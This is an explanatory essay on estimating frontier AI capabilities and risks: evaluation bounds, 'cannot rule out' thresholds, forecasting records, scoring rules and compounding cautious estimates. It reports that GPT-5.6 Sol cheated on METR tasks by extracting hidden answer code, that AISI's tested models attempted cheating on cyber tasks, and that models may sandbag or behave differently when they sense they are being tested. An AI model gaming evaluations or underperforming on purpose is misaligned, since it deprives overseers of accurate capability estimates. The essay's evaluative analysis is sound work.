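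These results can all be correct, because they come from different tasks. An assessor estimating the worst plausible behaviour should use AISI's result, since a model that behaves well in one test can still behave badly in another. The simulated coding work is a better guide to ordinary use, although it comes from the developer and compares Astra only with Sol.

AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. If so, it might have attacked more freely because no real person could get hurt, or held back because it expected testers to be watching. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

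### One model, three time horizons

Sometimes the scoring rule determines the estimate. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a "50% time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

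| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three legitimately, cheats on four and fails three. If the testers count the cheats as failures, the model succeeded 30% of the time, so its horizon is under 20 hours. If they count them as successes, it succeeded 70% of the time, so its horizon is over 20 hours. If they discard them, it solved three of six, which puts the horizon at about 20 hours, but that estimate is based on only six tasks instead of ten.

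Counting runs where the model cheated as failures gives a rough estimate of how much honest work an employer can expect. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. Counting those runs as successes assumes that similar shortcuts would exist in real work, where there is usually no hidden answer to find. But for hacking, finding hidden information is part of the skill. Discarding the runs would be fair only if the tasks the model cheated on were no harder for it than the rest, which seems unlikely.

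Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Sol's lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, and its highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Depending on which figure is used, the same runs could make Sol look unremarkable or far ahead of its rivals.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. These led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a best judgment. METR was right not to present the 270 hours as an upper bound, because that figure is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

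### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When testing leaves a serious possibility open, developers often write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. People easily confuse this with two stronger claims.

| Wording | What the assessor claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model "has been shown to" do this | It did so at least once, under stated conditions | A successful run that others can check |
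| The model "is likely to" be able to do this | It probably can, given all the evidence | A stated probability and the reasons for it |
| We "cannot rule out" that it can | Too much doubt remains to assume that it can't | Strong partial results, or tests too weak to settle the matter |

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company applies stronger safeguards unless the probability that its model has crossed the threshold is very small. Suppose the company sets the cutoff at 5%, and its assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed. The company must add safeguards, even though the assessor thinks the model probably hasn't crossed. A company that waited for a demonstration, or until crossing was more likely than not, would not add them yet.

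The cutoff matters because nobody can reduce the probability to zero. A company that never states its cutoff can call a 10% chance too high for one model and acceptable for the next.

OpenAI applied the rule to Astra before the model's release. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it was used as an agent.

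By 1 September, when OpenAI said it believed that Astra met the threshold, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These were demonstrations, but the conclusion that Astra could do the same across "many" critical systems was still a judgment. Irregular, an outside security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model left most of the company's medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest. The practical benefit of acting on doubt was that the stricter controls began more than three weeks before OpenAI reached its firmer conclusion.

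Chemical and biological thresholds are harder to settle in this way. Anthropic's "significantly help" threshold and OpenAI's High level for biology both concern what people with limited training could achieve with a model. Testers can watch a model attack a browser in a sealed environment, but they cannot ask a novice to build a biological weapon, so they rely on exam-style questions and harmless substitutes, such as a laboratory trial with novices. Doubt about whether a model has reached a biological threshold can therefore last much longer than the few weeks it lasted for Astra. Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent model had been "treated as" High in biology, which describes the company's response and leaves open what the model can do.

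METR described an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as a low-risk improvement and estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This is more informative than "cannot rule out" without a probability, because readers can disagree with it and later check it.

### Bounds that are too low, and bounds that exclude nothing

An upper bound fails if someone soon gets more out of the model than the testers said was possible. Weak testing is one cause, as the GPT-4 Turbo case shows, but even strong testers can misjudge how quickly models improve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded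 in all 12 attempts.

AISI described this result as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved it. But some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that no security team was watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do in that simulation, but not on what an attacker could do to a well-defended company.

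Models can also make a bound too low by sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. Further training may bring out a hidden ability when people can supply examples of good performance, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that this fails for abilities no human has. Cheating usually raises the score instead. AISI found that every model it tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand to keep cheating from inflating the results.

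Assessors can check their margins by recording each upper bound with its date and assumed attacker, then looking a year later at whether anyone with similar resources exceeded it. If this happens often, the margins are too small.

The opposite mistake is to set the upper bound so high that it would apply to almost any model. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can give complete assurance about a general-purpose system. He is right, so a company that insisted on complete assurance would have to place every model above every threshold. Customers would then pay for safeguards on harmless models, and staff would learn to ignore warnings that a model had crossed a threshold.

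Tests that are too easy also produce vague estimates. The longest task in one AISI cyber suite would take a person 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time, so AISI's upper error bars for both models were very wide. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, its interval for Sol ran to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be useful for planning.

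Testers can guard against this by including an older model and some tasks that they expect the new model to fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, so the test separated it from Astra. Neither model solved Irregular's hardest challenges, so testers can still use them to measure the next model. If testers reach the verdict "cannot rule out" for both a weak model and a strong one, they need harder tasks before that verdict can guide a decision.

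## Estimating what is most likely

A tester who wants an upper bound tries to find out what a model can do at its best. A decision-maker also needs a forecast of what will probably happen. Raising that forecast to be cautious doesn't improve it, because a forecast that is too high is just as wrong as one that is too low.

### How forecasters reach a best judgment

Forecasters start by writing a question that somebody can later settle, which is hard. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University agreed with that figure in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. But they thought it meant little for policy, because Metaculus defined parity by performance in graduate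 exams. A looser definition might have been closer to what people care about, but nobody could have agreed on whether it had been met.

Even a carefully worded forecasting question has awkward cases. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In its mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

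Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, also complicate forecasting because their makers revise them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that new versions did not always keep the old scale and that testers changed their procedures. A forecasting question should therefore specify the benchmark's version and the tools the model may use.

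The next step is to find a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened or where the existing trend leads. The FBI reported $10.3 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. If losses double again in three years, they will reach about $42 billion in 2028, which is between the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts of $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly.

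Forecasters often do worse when they depart from the trend. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast the answers to 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a forecaster who predicts a departure from the trend should be able to explain why.

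Several people should then write down their own estimates before they see anyone else's, because people tend to shift their estimates toward the first number they hear in a discussion. The assessor then pools the estimates, often by taking the median. In the tournament, pooling improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Pooling works because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it doesn't correct a mistake that everybody makes.

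The forecast also needs a range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the Institute's regular survey, attributes about half the variation in expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. A range that reflects only the typical expert's uncertainty will therefore understate the uncertainty of the group as a whole.

### Scoring the forecast

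Once the outcome is known, somebody has to score the forecast. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores (0.2 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.64, if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose she believes that the chance really is 20%. Her expected score depends on what she says.

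| What she says | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The 0.16 comes from 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, and no other answer gives a lower expected score. Whatever she believes, she minimizes her expected score by reporting that belief. If she believes q and says p, her expected score is (p − q)<sup>2</sup> + q(1 − q). Her answer doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

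Some scoring methods that seem fair reward false certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, criticised the popular idea of judging intelligence analysts by their "batting average". They imagined an analyst in 2012 who thought it 60% likely that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would stay in power that year. If she earns points equal to the probability she gave the true outcome, she can expect 0.6 points for saying he is certain to stay. Reporting her honest 60–40 split would earn her only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, on average, so an ambitious analyst would have a reason to hide her doubts.

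One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 20% chance will happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is whether about a fifth of the events she put at 20% took place. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains one day in ten, someone who gives a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

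### Officials who were too sure

Most people who advise governments never receive scores like these. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official assigned probabilities to 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

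When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.280, and about two thirds of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

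They also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%. A company could run the same check by asking half its experts for the chance that a model gives novices significant help, and the other half for the chance that it doesn't.

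A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before making their estimates. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). That is a real improvement for two minutes of reading, but answering 50% every time would have scored better.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials take more care over real decisions. Friedman mentions an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He advises treating a likely event as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. That may be sensible for questions like the ones he asked, but it would be absurd for rare disasters, because a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance should not raise that to 40% to correct for possible overconfidence.

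### The record on AI

Forecasters have repeatedly expected too little from AI on benchmarks. They expected too much in at least one trial of practical help.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (2021 contest) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 8.6% chance from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | AI systems achieved it in July 2025 |
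| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (late 2025) | 14% | At least 33% |
| When AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory test | After 2030 | April 2025 |
| Novices completing three laboratory tasks with help from mid-2025 AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

The MMLU forecasts came from a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters from another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

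In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on the Olympiad and three benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

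In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. But the test was small, and one reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

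The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

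By the time researchers checked, models had "already crossed this performance threshold", which experts had expected in the 2030s, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study. Judging by the published dates, models had probably overtaken individual experts before the survey and matched a top team shortly after it. SecureBio, which helped run the test, dates the first models to beat individual virologists to February 2024 in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The Forecasting Research Institute places the later result, by OpenAI's o3, in the months after the survey. By either date, the forecast was more than five years too late.

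After the condition came true, the Institute asked another group about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% again, rather than the 1.5% the first group had given for that case. The second group may have disagreed with the first, or people may not change their beliefs in the way they say they would.

The second survey also asked forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to finish the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the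 group with AI, virologists expected 40% to succeed, while superforecasters were the closest at 16%.

Raising every AI forecast in response to the benchmark record would have made the laboratory forecast worse. No one group deserves automatic trust either, since superforecasters did worst on the benchmarks and best on the trial. For now it seems reasonable to expect test scores to rise faster than most experts think, and to estimate separately what people will manage to do with the models. Expert forecasts can be checked again at the end of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by then the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey.

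### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much larger event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
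| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

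Each row assumes that its scenario comes true, so an overall forecast would also need the probability of each scenario. In an earlier survey, the Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. That figure is not the probability of rapid progress, because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be certain that those members would be wrong. The Institute first presented the answer as a probability and then corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel.

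The estimates depend at least as much on how disaster is defined. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is far above anything the Institute's panel gave for 2030. Most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of catastrophe the two groups were given, so anyone who quotes either figure should include its definition.

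### Whether extinction probabilities are worth stating

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to inform policy. They think a forecaster could defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. A forecaster could also reason from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a large one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will handle it.

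That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few had changed their minds.

Forecasters' records, which they usually cite in answer to such doubts, are almost no evidence of how they handle very rare events. If a forecaster says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, her estimate is ten thousand times too high, but the error worsens her Brier score by an average of only (0.01 − 0.000001)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.0001 points. Saying 50% when the true chance is 20% would worsen it by 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor compared a perfect forecaster with one who was identical except that she never went below 1%. They calculated that it would take on the order of a trillion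 forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably which was better.

They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts the release of AI models takes something away from people who would have used them. It therefore owes those people a reason they could accept, which should be stronger than a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 3%.

Defenders of stating probabilities reply that everybody makes these estimates anyway. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has made a vague forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader commented under their essay, it is hard to be confident of that if the risk is as unknowable as they say.

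Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal inconsistencies. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a crippling AI cyberattack at 1%, and says that after such an attack she would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. Her last two figures imply that the chance of extinction is at least one in 100,000, ten times her first estimate. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had described extinction as "extremely unlikely" throughout.

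Another reply is that changes in a forecast are informative. In mid-December 2021 the Metaculus crowd gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of political events and AI milestones. The example doesn't show that forecasting works for extinction.

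The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between how accurate people in the tournament were on the short-term questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. So nobody can yet tell which extinction forecasts are better by checking who was right about benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they discuss bias. They give several reasons why forecasts of extinction may be too high, such as that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They set aside the reasons why forecasts may be too low, because they hold that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. It is the decision-maker's job to assign that burden, and an assessor estimating what is most likely has to look for errors in both directions. An extinction probability seems good enough to show that informed people take the danger seriously, but it is much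 too weak to help a government choose between a rule that costs $1 billion and one that costs $10 billion.

### Belief and Plausibility

Part of the problem is that people use one number to express both how likely an event is and how little anyone knows about it. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposed reporting two further quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

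In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. You know that two sides are not stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you assume instead that each hidden side has an even chance of being a star, the probability is 5/12. You have no evidence about the hidden sides, so you can't tell which assumption is better.

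Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 among three quantities: certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In the die example, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out the ignorance.

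Now take an expert who says that the chance of catastrophe is 25%. She could mean either of these.

| What the expert has in mind | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the odds, and they are one in four | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| She knows next to nothing, and the little she knows points three to one against | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 |

A decision-maker should treat these two experts very differently, because the first has finished her research and the second might change her mind completely after one good experiment. The second triplet also combines the evidence and the worst plausible case by showing that there is almost no evidence that the catastrophe will happen and almost none that it won't. Plausibility here is a numerical version of "cannot rule out". It measures how far the evidence leaves the event open, not how bad the event would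 be.

The triplets may also show what people disagree about. Lohn discusses a study in which a concerned group put the risk of extinction at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001, which is 250 times lower. The concerned group could hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. The groups would then agree on the strength of the evidence for extinction and differ only on the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them the two questions that would have settled it, which are how strong the evidence is for extinction and how strong it is against. Lohn wants policymakers to ask both questions about an event, as well as asking for its probability.

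The drawback is that the answers don't give the decision-maker a single number to act on. If a company adds safeguards whenever the chance of a danger exceeds 5%, the second expert's Belief is far below that threshold and her Plausibility is far above it. Her probability of 25% is no more reliable, because it depends on leaving out the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would make it almost 50%. When people know very little, Plausibility will be close to 1 for almost any disaster, so a company that acted on it alone would again put every model above every threshold.

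Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of no catastrophe, their views conflict, and the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. Dempster's rule, the standard method, discards the conflict and scales up what remains, which gives a Belief of about 0.04. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

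If two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, their combined estimate can be 4% or 32%. The low figure makes sense if each expert has separate evidence against catastrophe, because two independent reasons are stronger than one. If they have read the same articles, the rule for combining estimates counts the same evidence twice, and Lohn recommends a different method that behaves more like an average.

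When estimates conflict more sharply, Dempster's rule can produce nonsense. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a software fault caused an accident and 1% sure that it was operator error, while another is 99% sure that it was sabotage and 1% sure that it was operator error. Combining their estimates with the rule makes operator error completely certain, because it is the only explanation to which both give any weight. Lohn admits that such "strange and varied outcomes" are an important shortcoming, and that analysts' Belief and Plausibility figures may be less accurate than their probabilities because they have had more practice with probabilities.

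His two extra questions take little effort and are worth asking. The rules for merging the answers are much less useful, and an assessor would usually do better to publish each expert's triplet and explain why the triplets differ.

### Words for probability and for confidence

American and British intelligence agencies separate likelihood from evidence more simply, by using standard phrases. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British analysts use a scale called the Probability Yardstick.

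| American phrase | Meaning | British phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
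| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The scales stop a writer from using "likely" to mean 60% while a reader takes it to mean 90%, but they don't make the writer more accurate. When Friedman had some officials answer in standard American phrases, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The Institute panel's forecasts of 1% and 2% both fall in the lowest American band, and 0.08% falls below it, so an assessor of extreme risks should also give the number.

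Analysts in both countries can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. This rating describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. The American directive forbids putting it in the same sentence as the likelihood. Otherwise, someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" may think an attack is unlikely.

On both scales, 25% is "unlikely". Both of Lohn's experts would therefore call a catastrophe unlikely, the first with high confidence and the second with low confidence. A biological assessment could use the same form: "This model is unlikely to enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. Our confidence is low because the only available trial used older models."

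## Moving from capability to harm without piling up caution

Even a good forecast of a model's capabilities leaves most of the risk unestimated. For harm to occur, someone has to want to misuse the model, get past its safeguards, get useful help from it, succeed, and do damage. An assessor who leans slightly toward caution at each step can end up with an overall estimate far more extreme than intended, while using only mid-range guesses can make the estimate too low.

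### From ability to damage

Assessors usually estimate misuse by multiplying several factors. In this invented example, criminals use one type of attack against small companies, and a new AI model makes the attack easier.

| Factor (invented) | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
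| Damage per success | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $23.8 million |

The expected loss more than doubles, even though no factor rises by more than half. Before safeguards, the model adds $13.8 million a year to the expected loss. If safeguards prevented three quarters of that, about $3.4 million would remain.

Tests of the model mainly help estimate the chance of success. The number of groups that try depends on things like policing and how profitable the crime is, and the damage depends on whether victims kept backups. To estimate these, an assessor needs data from police forces and insurers, and often has to guess.

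The steps within an attack can also depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers can break into a network, and half know how to steal data once inside. A quarter of attackers can do both if the two skills are unrelated, but half can if the same people have both skills. The assessor should therefore estimate how likely each step is given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

### When four cautious guesses make an extreme one

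In another invented case, the yearly loss is the product of four uncertain factors. For each factor, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is more than five times the median estimate. Each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so there is also a 5% chance that the true value is less than a fifth of the median estimate.

A cautious assessor might enter the 95th percentile for every factor. With four factors, each five times its central estimate at that percentile, the product is 625 times the central estimate. If the factors are independent, they will hardly ever all be that high together, so the product is well above its own 95th percentile, even though every input was a 95th percentile.

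The logarithms of the factors add, and the standard deviation of a sum of independent quantities grows with the square root of their number. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 5 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.98, for one factor and twice that, about 1.96, for four. The 95th percentile of the product is therefore 5<sup>2</sup>, or 25, times the median. The careful assessor's estimate of 625 times the median is 3.29 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, at about the 99.95th percentile, so the true loss has about one chance in 2,000 of exceeding it.

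This changes if the factors are correlated. If one factor can be at its 95th percentile only when the other three are too, 625 is the correct 95th percentile.

| Multiples of the median loss | Independent factors | Correlation of 0.5 between logarithms | Factors that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 120 | 2,100 |
| 95th percentile | 25 | 162 | 625 |
| Chance that the loss exceeds 625 | 0.05% | 1.9% | 5% |

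The same four ranges can justify a 95th percentile of 25 or of 625, and the ranges alone don't show which is right. For AI misuse, some dependence seems likely. If a model turns out to be more capable than its tests suggested, more people will probably try to misuse it, more of them will succeed, and they will attack more valuable targets. An assessor who assumes independence to simplify the arithmetic could underestimate the 95th percentile by a factor of 25.

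Using only medians causes a different error. Multiplying four medians gives the median of the product, but the mean is 6.8 times higher even when the factors are independent. A company that wants the expected loss, perhaps to decide how much to spend on safeguards, would get a figure much too small.

An analyst can avoid both errors by carrying the full range of every factor, and any links between factors, through the whole calculation before taking the median, the mean or a high percentile. The decision-maker can then choose which of these to act on.

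### Cancer and the cost of prudence

American regulators had this argument over chemicals in the 1980s. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised federal agencies for making a cautious choice at almost every step in estimating cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound", a figure the true risk almost certainly did not exceed. Its senior officials usually saw no other estimate.

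EPA assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. To estimate the highest risk to any individual, they imagined someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals as well as malignant ones. They converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times higher. Studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.

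Nichols and Zeckhauser calculated that if assessors set five independent factors at twice their expected values and multiply them, their answer will be 32 times the expected risk. Real cases could be worse. When analysts studied perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, they tried only two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

They also argued that piled-up caution could make the public less safe, because it exaggerates some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A causes 10 deaths a year and chemical B causes 100. If assessors overstate A a hundredfold and B twofold, they will report 1,000 deaths for A and 200 for B. A regulator with the money to control only one will choose A, even though B kills more people.

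This is a strong argument against comparing upper bounds, but the perchloroethylene figures don't show that the highest estimate was wrong. Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded that the science of the time could not determine which assumptions were best. Their factor of 32 also depends on the five factors being independent.

Adam Finkel, who directed health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, argued in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* that risk estimates were often not cautious at all. He was replying to critics in Congress who accused risk assessors of overcaution.

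That reply deserves to be taken seriously because people vary in how easily they get cancer, so a figure that is cautious for an average person may be too low for a sensitive one. The EPA tried to allow for this variation by using data from the most sensitive strain of animal. Nichols and Zeckhauser correctly objected that an estimate for the whole population should count the less sensitive people too, but a regulator may also have a duty to the sensitive ones.

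An estimate can also be several times the median without exceeding the mean, as the four-factor example shows. And if assessors leave out a way people are exposed, their estimate can be too low even if they double every factor they include. So assessors can't tell whether an estimate is too high by counting its cautious assumptions.

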